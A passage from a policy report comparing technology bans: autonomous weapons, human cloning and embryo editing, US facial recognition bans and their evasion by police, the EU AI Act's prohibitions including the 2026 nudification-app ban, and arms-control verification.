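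Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules rely on human judgement. Courts can later examine how an officer weighed expected civilian deaths against a military advantage. If a machine chose the target, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander may each have a plausible excuse. The expert group agreed that nobody may transfer responsibility to a machine, but a court would still need a way to decide which person to convict.

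Rosert and Sauer accept that armies could sometimes use autonomous weapons lawfully, and that the technology might one day comply with the law at least as well as remotely operated weapons do. They therefore prefer the argument from dignity, which would hold even if the software improved. On this argument, a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets treats them as objects, even if it sorts them correctly.

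This argument may not persuade defence ministries. Someone killed by an artillery shell also dies without anybody having considered them as a person, and the laws of war permit artillery. Supporters of a ban have to reply that a human at least decided to fire, and people differ a great deal over how much that matters. They can also make the more practical argument that weapons reacting to each other at machine speed could start or escalate a war that no government wanted, however accurate the weapons are.

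Opponents' strongest argument is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, but it supports less than they want. If autonomy helps civilians only when armies use it properly, that is a reason to define proper use. The argument counts against a total ban but hardly at all against the ICRC's proposed restrictions. It does count against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would forbid even a weapon that targeted people more carefully than a soldier does.

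### Autonomous weapons in use

People who follow the fighting disagree about how common autonomous weapons already are. Activists cited by the Associated Press say armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few conflicts but have not deployed them widely. Reuters mentions growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The article in Transformer goes further and describes daily casualties in Ukraine.

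Part of the disagreement probably comes from the definition. Paragraph 25 covers a drone that finds a vehicle on its own but not one that follows a vehicle its pilot has picked, and the wreckage may look identical. A journalist who counts both kinds will report far more autonomous weapons than one who counts only the first.

Whatever the right number is, the use of these weapons in war has weakened the objection that talks are premature, which troubled the campaign in 2020. But campaigners can no longer win a ban before the weapons are used, as they did with blinding lasers. Armies that use autonomous weapons have started to learn what they are good for. Jamming gives these armies a reason to want more autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps flying when a remotely piloted one is lost.

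Campaigners against landmines also opposed a weapon already in use, and they overcame its military appeal partly with evidence about victims. Campaigners against autonomous weapons will have trouble collecting such evidence. To show that an autonomous weapon killed somebody, an investigator would need to know what the software was doing when the person was killed, and the army that fired the weapon keeps that information.

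Battlefield use is therefore a reason to prefer the two-part proposal to a total ban. Armies will not give up the kinds of autonomy they already depend on, but they may still renounce kinds they do not yet rely on. They may not yet rely on drones that hunt people without a human choosing the target, though the war in Ukraine gives both sides a reason to develop them. The expert group is not due to report until 2028.

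## Total and partial bans: human cloning

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and allow others. Negotiations over a partial ban like this can fail even when almost everyone agrees which part of the technology is unacceptable. Between 2001 and 2005, governments at the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed the birth of cloned children, but they never agreed on a treaty because they couldn't settle what else it should prohibit.

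The scope of a demand is the set of acts the proposed ban would cover. A total ban covers every use of a technology, and a partial ban covers only some. The choice between them is hardest when the same method can be used for one purpose that nearly everyone rejects and another that many people value.

### One method with two uses

Both kinds of human cloning begin with a procedure called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a cell from a person's body. If the egg develops into an embryo, the embryo has almost the same DNA as that person.

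In reproductive cloning, a doctor then places the embryo in a woman's womb so that she can give birth to a child. Scientists used this method to make Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996. In cloning for research, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. They hope to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

Reproductive and research cloning use the same procedures until somebody decides to implant the embryo. A ban on reproductive cloning alone would therefore let laboratories perfect the steps before implantation, while a ban on both would stop research that might help patients. Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that, for people who believe human life begins at fertilization, research cloning is reproductive too, because it has already created a human being.

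### The negotiation at the United Nations

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, they left out research cloning because they did not think a broader proposal could succeed. German law already banned both kinds, but Germany's legal adviser, Christian Müch, called the narrow scope a "tactical consideration" and said he wanted to "win the race against irresponsible scientists". His interviewer worked for C-Fam, a group campaigning for a total ban, which published his remarks in *UN Begins Considering "Clone and Kill" Convention*.

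In 2002 Peter Tomka, the chairman of the negotiating committee, reported general agreement that states should ban reproductive cloning, according to a United Nations press release. States disagreed only about the scope of the ban. By the autumn of 2003 there were two rival drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries sponsored a total ban on human cloning, while fourteen countries, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a narrower ban.

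Delegates never voted on either proposal. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The country-by-country record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that all fourteen sponsors of the narrow ban voted for the delay, as did France and Germany, while no sponsor of the total ban did. The governments most committed to a ban on reproductive cloning evidently preferred no treaty for the time being to the risk of a total ban.

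The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but governments did not change their positions. In 2004 Belgium presented the narrow draft as a compromise. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, its delegate argued that the text neither recommended research cloning nor stopped any state from banning it. That November, governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration.

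The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Even counting the seven countries that later told the UN they had meant to vote in favour, fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments can read this as a total ban or as permission for research cloning, depending on whether they think such research violates human dignity. Britain's ambassador called the text ambiguous and said it might sow confusion about the research, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Of the two countries that had started the process, Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

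### Whether the narrower ban would have passed

The world may have lost a ban on reproductive cloning because some states overreached, but that depends on how supporters of a total ban ranked the alternatives. In a hypothetical assembly of 100 states, 45 want a total ban, 40 want a partial ban and 15 want no treaty. If the 45 see a partial ban as a useful first step, it passes 85 to 15. If they think it worse than no treaty, it fails 60 to 40. The total ban also fails, 55 to 45, if the 40 prefer no treaty to a total ban.

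The UN negotiation looked much more like the second case. Many supporters of a total ban thought that prohibiting only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse cloning for research. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning* went further, arguing that the French and German treaty would have required the destruction of every cloned embryo, since it let scientists create embryos but did not allow them to be born. C-Fam counted the treaty's failure as a victory before knowing what would replace it. In the laser negotiations, by contrast, states that wanted to ban production accepted a ban on use and transfer as better than nothing.

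Given the agreement Tomka described, the narrow ban would probably have passed if no state had demanded a total one. But France and Germany could not have prevented that demand by asking for less, because they had asked for the narrow ban from the start. The governments that opposed them had a different aim, which was to protect embryos. The 2003 vote also does not prove that a majority wanted the narrow ban, since some of the 80 states may only have wanted more time.

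UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, later reconsidered the narrow demand. In 2008 a working group of its bioethics committee recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. According to Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, government representatives resisted because they expected the old quarrel to start again. Germany and Brazil supported leaving things as they were, and one of the committee's experts asked why a treaty that had seemed timely in 2001 was now premature. The committee dropped the idea in 2011. Governments were more receptive in 2015, but by 2017 UNESCO had not started drafting a treaty.

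This is evidence against the view that the narrow ban could easily have been obtained, although it is imperfect evidence because the delegates remembered the first dispute. A treaty limited to willing states, like the one on landmines, might have been easier to obtain, but it would probably have left out the United States and many other supporters of a total ban.

### National laws and the European protocol

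European governments had already agreed on a narrow text. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. By Langlois's count, only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits reproductive cloning, but only where EU law applies.

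About 46 countries, less than a quarter of the world's total, have formally banned human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated list that appears to be old. The exact number depends partly on what counts as a ban. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found that no two had identical rules. France, Germany, Iceland and Italy prohibited both reproductive and non-reproductive cloning, while South Korea prohibited reproductive cloning and had no rule on non-reproductive cloning. Israel had a moratorium on reproductive cloning. India had only guidelines, which rejected reproductive cloning but might have allowed research.

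Langlois notes that most of these laws define cloning by a specific technique, somatic cell nuclear transfer, so they would not cover a newer way of making a clone.

The United States led the international push for a total ban without having passed one itself. Members of Congress introduced the first bill against cloning in March 1997, days after the news about Dolly, but neither it nor any later bill became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The House of Representatives passed total bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not, partly because of the same dispute over research. Some states, including California, have banned reproductive cloning.

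### Why nobody has cloned a person

Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, states that scientists have never succeeded in cloning a person. Legal bans are one possible explanation, but there are at least three others, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
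|---|---|
| Law | People try cloning in countries that allow it, but not in similar countries that ban it |
| Professional norms | Capable scientists turn down offers that are legal and well paid |
| Medical danger | Attempts begin once cloning becomes reliable in monkeys and other animals close to humans |
| Weak demand | Few people want a clone even where cloning is legal and safe |

Law alone is a poor explanation for why no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. If three-quarters of countries had no ban, a determined cloner had plenty of places to go. Bans may still have mattered, because they covered many of the countries with the best laboratories, and moving a team abroad is expensive.

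Medical danger and technical difficulty are a good explanation for why no cloned baby was born in the early years. According to Langlois, scientists did not achieve even research cloning with this method until 2013, so for 17 years after Dolly's birth, cloning a baby was probably impossible regardless of the law. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, describes cloning as still inefficient and costly in animals. People on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agree that trying it on humans now would endanger mother and child.

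Professional norms are hard to separate from this danger, because a doctor who refuses to clone someone may be following a norm, fearing a deformed baby or both. Weak demand is also a plausible explanation, since most infertile couples can use IVF or a donor. Hi-News.ru's *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026), a Russian popular-science article, argues that human cloning is dangerous, inefficient and of no use to anybody, and that these obstacles matter more than ethics or government bans. This fits the record, but nobody can measure demand for cloning while no clinic can offer it safely.

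The agreement against cloning may therefore be less firm than it looks. Some opponents think a clone would suffer from being a copy of someone else, and they would object even if the procedure were safe. Others object only to the risk, and it is unclear how many they are. If cloning became as safe as IVF, bans would lose this second group's support, and defenders of cloning would appeal to reproductive freedom.

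### Edited embryos as a test

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass on the change. Scientific bodies oppose using it in pregnancies for now, as they do cloning, but it is technically much easier than cloning. An embryologist can inject CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, into an egg during otherwise ordinary IVF.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison, and also convicted two of his colleagues. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. Stein (2025) reported on American public radio that He Jiankui has gone "from repentant to defiant" since his release and has vowed to resume the work.

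Professional disapproval and existing rules did not stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies. This suggests that they were not enough to stop human cloning either, and that its difficulty was a large part of what prevented it. The comparison rests on one ambitious scientist, though, and he was prosecuted only afterwards. A clear criminal law might have deterred him.

Embryo editing has the same problem of scope as cloning. Parents could use it to spare a child a serious disease or to try to make the child taller or cleverer. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why the medical need is small. Most couples who carry a harmful gene can already have doctors test their IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of such births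 at fewer than a dozen a year in the United States, although in sub-Saharan Africa there may be thousands of couples whose embryos would all have sickle cell disease.

Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, concluded from these small numbers that editing embryos is "only for enhancement". A partial ban that allowed editing against disease would therefore help few families, at least in rich countries, and might give clinics a reason to keep widening the definition of disease. But editing may be the only way for those few couples to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs, and a total ban denies them that because of what other parents might do.

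American law makes no such exception. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Undark calls this a de facto moratorium. The moratorium lapses if Congress leaves the rider out, so opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it.

In May 2025 three organizations in the field of cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". One serious risk is that CRISPR may edit only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure the rest are healthy. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to the editing company Preventive, was more optimistic. She said in June 2025 that the technology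 would be ready for patients in three to five years.

Companies began to announce plans soon after the call for a moratorium. NPR (2025) reported in August that Manhattan Project, also known as Manhattan Genomics, was the first to say publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that one founder, Eriona Hysolli, blamed a separately governed company of the same name in the Cayman Islands. The other, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the American rider would not apply.

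The science is also advancing. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos using a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer them. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that in September Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, safety will no longer be a reason for a ban, and legislators will have to decide whether they object to gene editing even when the babies are healthy.

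## Exceptions, enforcement and repeal: facial recognition and other banned AI uses

Facial recognition software makes fewer mistakes than it did in 2019, when San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its own departments to use it. Opponents of the technology are therefore already losing the argument that it is too inaccurate, just as opponents of edited babies may eventually lose the argument that editing is unsafe. Exceptions, enforcement and repeal strongly affected what happened to San Francisco's ban and to the European Union's later ban on certain uses of AI.

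An exception permits something a rule would otherwise forbid. Enforcement requires someone who can discover a breach, has authority over the offender and is willing to use it. Repeal ends a rule for everyone, whereas a state that withdraws from a treaty frees only itself. Legislators can loosen a ban without repealing it by adding exceptions until it merely restricts the use it once prohibited.

### Three ways to recognize a face

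Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others. If two lists are close enough, the software reports a probable match.

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored picture, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A database search takes a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and looks for similar faces among thousands or millions of mugshots or driving licence photos. Live identification compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watch list and alerts the police to any match.

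The more comparisons facial recognition software makes, the more mistakes it makes. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station each day, five of them are on a watch list, and the software recognizes four of the five. If it also raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 other people, the police get about ten false alarms and four correct ones a day, so most of the people they stop are not on the list. If the false alarm rate falls to one in a million, they get one false alarm every ten days, and nearly all their stops are correct.

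Campaigners could point to victims of such mistakes. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving licence photo to a shop's video. Williams is Black, and researchers had already found that many programs made more errors on darker faces. But an argument based on errors gets weaker as the software improves, and legislators can respond to it without a ban, for example by requiring a minimum level of accuracy.

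The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that police should not have facial recognition even if it never made a mistake, because they would be too tempted to fly a drone over a protest and identify the crowd. Greater accuracy would make this problem worse.

This second argument fits live identification best. Even a careful, law-abiding police force that scans a street has to check every face on it, so people lose their anonymity whenever the system works as intended. Passers-by keep their anonymity when police search mugshots for one suspect, and everyone does when a phone recognizes its owner. Campaigners who want to ban all police use of the technology must therefore also argue that police who have it for one purpose will go on to use it for others. The EFF argues this too, citing officers who have broken their own departments' rules on the technology.

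### The American bans

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed its ban on 14 May 2019. The ordinance prohibited city departments from using facial recognition and restricted their access to other surveillance equipment, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*. Then-supervisor Aaron Peskin wrote it, according to American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance*, and civil-liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported it.

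Many of the campaigners who demanded a ban usually asked for less. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* describes local laws, fourteen by the time New York City adopted one, that make police disclose their surveillance technology and let residents and councillors comment before officers use it. These laws generally do not ban anything outright.

The San Francisco ordinance bound only the city's own departments. No city council had any power over the facial recognition databases that Fortune (2019) described. Fortune reported that about half of all Americans were already in a database that police could search, and that the FBI's main system held about 411 million photos.

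The ordinance also covered more than its supporters intended. Nobody had campaigned against one-to-one matching on a phone, but the ordinance's definition did not distinguish it from a police search. This made city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognizing their owner's face, a problem under the ban. In December 2019, the supervisors amended the ordinance to let departments keep such devices if they had no good alternative and employees typed in a passcode instead.

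Oakland, Berkeley, Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans within about a year and a half. Portland also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

### Repeal and loosening

Virginia reversed itself fastest. From July 2021, local police could not buy or use facial recognition unless the state legislature first gave permission. A year later, a new law let them use it for a list of purposes, with software that had scored at least 98 percent in federal accuracy tests. Legislators turned the complaint about errors into a technical standard, but they still forbade police to track people live in public, where the case for a ban did not depend on errors.

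New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and in July 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes. San Francisco voters passed Proposition E in March 2024, which allowed police drones with facial recognition, according to SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024).

Several of these bans were passed during a period of protest against the police, and the reversals came after murders had risen sharply across the United States. A local ban is easy to win because it needs only a majority on one council, but a later majority can repeal it just as easily. The police department will still be there to ask for repeal, while the campaigners may have moved on.

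### Searches by other means

Some police forces got around bans that were still in force. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported, from police documents, that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photos through facial recognition for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times since the ban and got no matches. Austin's had done so at least 13 times since 2020, with more success, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

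Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* adds that the San Francisco requests went to police in nearby Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. It quotes Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of the city: "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

Police elsewhere had openly claimed a right to do this. In The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), the police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said the department could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law contained no such exception. Easthampton's police accepted results from other agencies but not from businesses.

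Part of this dispute is about how bans are worded. If a law bans only "using" facial recognition, an officer who emails a photo to a colleague in the next town for a search can argue that he has not used it. San Francisco's ordinance closed that gap by also forbidding departments to use information obtained with the technology, but the broader wording did not stop officers from sending the requests.

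The ban probably prevented many facial recognition searches by police, so SFist's suggestion that it "may have been a sham" seems too harsh. Only five searches in five years are known, which is very few for a large city's police. The true number may be higher, since reporters could count only the requests that left a record.

The evasion in New Orleans was far more serious. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes how officers worked with Project NOLA, a private organization run by a former policeman. Its network has about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can recognize faces. The system can alert officers when someone on its watch list walks past and trace a person's movements through up to 30 days of recordings.

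City law at the time allowed limited use of facial recognition in investigations but banned it as a "surveillance tool". Police secretly used the live system for two years, and it played a part in dozens of arrests. The people arrested were not told about the system, so they could not challenge its use in court. The department had supposedly paused the arrangement in April 2025, shortly before the Post exposed it, and the police chief then promised to obey the ordinance. Emails obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber show that officers were still sending photos to Project NOLA that November.

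Wollenweber complained about the officers, but the department dismissed the complaints on the ground that sending the requests did not count as using facial recognition. The department was judging its own officers by its own reading of the law. Project NOLA, as a private body, did not have to open its records. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but the evidence comes largely from the police department's own emails.

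A written law failed to stop live identification in New Orleans, though the council declined to pass a new law endorsing the arrangement. Almost no other American city has tried live identification, even without a ban. Tampa's police did in 2001, but logs obtained by the ACLU showed that the system had not identified a single person in the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on because they expected public opposition. Public disapproval has therefore restrained live identification in cities that have no ban.

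### The case for regulated use

People can support regulated use of facial recognition without defending what happened in New Orleans. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued when San Francisco passed its ban that "good oversight and proper guidance" could ensure appropriate use. A detective with a picture of a murderer but no name can ask witnesses and colleagues whether they know the face, but people make mistakes about faces too. Software can search faster and among far more people. If police must find independent evidence before arresting anyone, a false match does much less harm to an innocent person.

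Opponents of bans can also use officers' evasions as an argument against them. An officer who is allowed to run a facial recognition search will fill in a form that a judge or defence lawyer can later read, but under a ban the officer can ask a friend in the next town to run the search. A ban might therefore leave the public knowing less about searches than a restriction would.

New Orleans's law allowed facial recognition under certain conditions, which officers ignored. On this evidence, San Francisco's broad ban held up better than New Orleans's narrower rule, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete bans on weapons usually outlast partial ones. But two cities are a small sample, and New Orleans also had a private camera network whose operators were ready to help the police.

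The benefit to public safety is also uncertain. The technology may be useful despite five failed searches in San Francisco. Police in New Orleans made dozens of arrests with it, but they might have caught the same people another way, so the arrests don't show that it reduced crime. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar cities with and without the technology, and account for the possibility that cities adopt it because crime is rising.

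### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union tried to combine a ban with regulated use. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems that meet certain requirements, but Article 5 forbids a short list of practices. The list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, had eight prohibitions at first, and the EU added two in 2026.

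| Prohibited practice | Main limit on the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only where significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Applies only where significant harm results or is likely |
| Scoring people by their social behaviour | Applies only where the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the original context |
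| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting facial images for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
| Sorting people by race, religion or similar traits using their bodily features | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data allowed |
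| Live identification in public by police | Allowed for three purposes |
| Making sexual images of real people without consent (from December 2026) | Exempts cartoons and some medical uses |
| Making child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | Exempts authorized police work and safety testing |

Almost every row describes a purpose or an effect. For example, the same emotion-recognition software is illegal in an office but classed as high-risk at a border. Several respondents to a public consultation wanted to ban it in migration too. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) answered that nobody had yet shown the high-risk rules to be insufficient there.

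The live identification rule has the most detailed exceptions. Police may scan faces in public to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may also do it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, in advance except in emergencies.

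The prohibition does not cover searches of recorded video, which count as high-risk, or private companies, which have to follow data protection law instead.

Campaigners reply that exceptions like these undo the ban. To be able to search for a missing child, a city has to install the cameras, software and watch lists in advance. Once it has a working system for live identification, only legal paperwork prevents officers from using it at a protest. Someone who sees a camera in the street can't tell whether police switched it on for a kidnapping or for something else. A complete ban would be closer to a bright line, a rule whose breach people can recognize without weighing the circumstances, because any working live system would violate it.

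This objection is strong where police supervise themselves, as they did in New Orleans, but weaker where a judge actually examines every request and refuses some. A complete ban might also mean that some kidnapped children are found later or not at all, a possibility campaigners seldom say much about. Whether the European exceptions stay narrow will depend on courts and regulators.

### Enforcement since 2025

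The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that breaks the prohibitions faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a long time there was almost nobody to enforce the EU AI Act's prohibitions. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. Sources also disagreed about when enforcement could start. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* put it at August 2025, when the provisions on fines took effect, while the Commission's report gave August 2026. A year after the prohibitions began to apply, no authority had announced an enforcement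 action.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand documents, examine models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities are still responsible for most cases against ordinary companies and police forces.

Companies may have dropped products on their lawyers' advice, which leaves no public record, or there may have been few such products in Europe to begin with, so the absence of cases does not mean that the prohibitions failed. But no court has tested the wording, which matters because so much of Article 5 depends on phrases like "significant harm".

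### The ban on sexual image tools

When the Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, because they had so little experience applying it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no new prohibition either (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Yet on 2 December 2026 it became illegal in the EU to sell or use "nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a real person into a realistic nude image of them.

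Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. In January, 57 members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to confirm that such tools were illegal (Sumsub, *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps*, 2026). Spain proposed a new prohibition in February. By March, the Council, where national governments vote, and the Parliament had both included one in their negotiating positions. They agreed on a text on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

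This speed was partly luck. A bill to amend the AI Act was already before the legislature, and it had to pass before 2 August, when expensive rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have taken effect. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* says that legislators gave the delay to those rules "utmost priority". Companies that wanted the delay had good reason not to hold up the bill over nudification apps. Belgium supported the prohibition but warned in February that it must not slow down the rest of the bill, according to comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

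The demand also had features that had helped earlier campaigns. The apps cause harm when they work as intended, and their many victims were easy to sympathize with. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that 98 percent of AI-generated pornographic videos online are made without the subject's consent and that 99 percent target women. Hardly anybody with influence wanted the apps. Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, expected a ban to cost most AI companies very little because they already tried to block such images. Police forces, by contrast, had practical reasons to fight for facial recognition.

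Existing law also left a gap. The Commission concluded that Article 5's rule against manipulation did not apply to nudification apps, because they do not trick their victims into doing anything. The EU's Digital Services Act covers X, but many separate nudification apps fall outside it, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* explains.

### A ban with a duty inside it

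*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans companies outright from selling a system whose intended purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the law only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. In effect, this second rule requires companies to install filters and respond to misuse. Users break the law only if they set out to make such images.

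The legislators could hardly have gone further without banning image generators, since a model that can draw a person and can draw a nude can probably combine the two. According to the regulation's preamble, companies may keep developing the technical capability. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the result was "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on purpose and use, not the technology.

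The line is clear for an app advertised as a way to undress people, but much less clear for a general chatbot. Article 5 now requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, but the preamble allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A company whose filter fails once in ten thousand attempts could argue that it complies, even though that failure rate would produce many victims if the chatbot had millions of users.

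Critics found other gaps. Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, told Soares that some Muslim women would experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, though the law does not treat it as intimate. Semenzin also wants anyone who makes an image to have to prove they had consent. Under the regulation, companies whose products are meant for intimate images are expected to collect proof of consent, which partly addresses her concern.

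In June 2026 most national authorities still could not enforce the ban because their parliaments had not passed the necessary laws. Berdaï named Italy and Denmark among the few countries that had. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when it took effect in December, and were open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

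## Verification: whether cheating can be seen

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. European authorities can demand a company's documents and fine it for selling a banned AI system, but no authority has that power over rival states. A government that gives up a weapon therefore has to judge for itself whether its rivals have done the same. If it can't tell, it may keep the weapon as insurance, even if it would prefer that nobody had it.

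### Bans that need no inspectors

Many agreements operate without inspections. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 protocol on gas and the CCW among those with no formal verification system.

Rivals can accept some doubt about whether the other side is complying if cheating would bring little advantage. An army that hid a stock of expanding bullets would hardly be more likely to win a war, so its enemies have little reason to search its depots.

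Rivals can also do without inspectors if violations are easy to see. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Communications of the ACM by a supporter of such a ban, notes that outsiders can prove after the fact that an army used mines or blinding lasers, so groups like the ICRC can expose violators. This works only if it is soon enough to learn of a violation after the weapon has been used, which it would not be for a rival's secret nuclear weapons.

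Sometimes a state's own intelligence services can give enough warning of cheating. Treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build one and usually did so in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long "from one source or another", according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Satellites later allowed states to count missile silos without inspections too.

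### The inspection tradeoff

Inspectors are needed when a country could gain by cheating and spies might miss it. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to inspections, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and each could prove its honesty by letting the other look wherever it liked. They argue that inspectors see more than the banned weapon, so a team that searches a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

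In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. Their result can be put as a simple condition. Let t be how intrusive the inspections are. A(t) is assurance, the chance that inspectors catch a violation in time to respond. E(t) is exposure, the military value of the other secrets they learn. Both rise with t. A deal is possible only if some level t satisfies both

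A(t) ≥ a and E(t) ≤ e,

where a is the least assurance the inspecting state will accept and e is the most exposure the inspected state can tolerate. The limit e comes from the inspecting state's own temptations. Beyond it, that state has learned so much that it would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement.

Suppose the level of inspection at a factory, t, runs from 0 (no inspectors) to 10 (inspectors anywhere at any time). Each step adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a cheat, and the inspecting state insists on 60 percent, so t must be at least 6. If each step also exposes 5 points' worth of secrets and the inspected state can tolerate 40, t can be at most 8, and both states can accept any level from 6 to 8. If the same factory were inside a secret military base, where each step exposes 10 points, the inspected state would accept at most 4. The inspecting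 state would still need at least 6, so they could not reach a deal.

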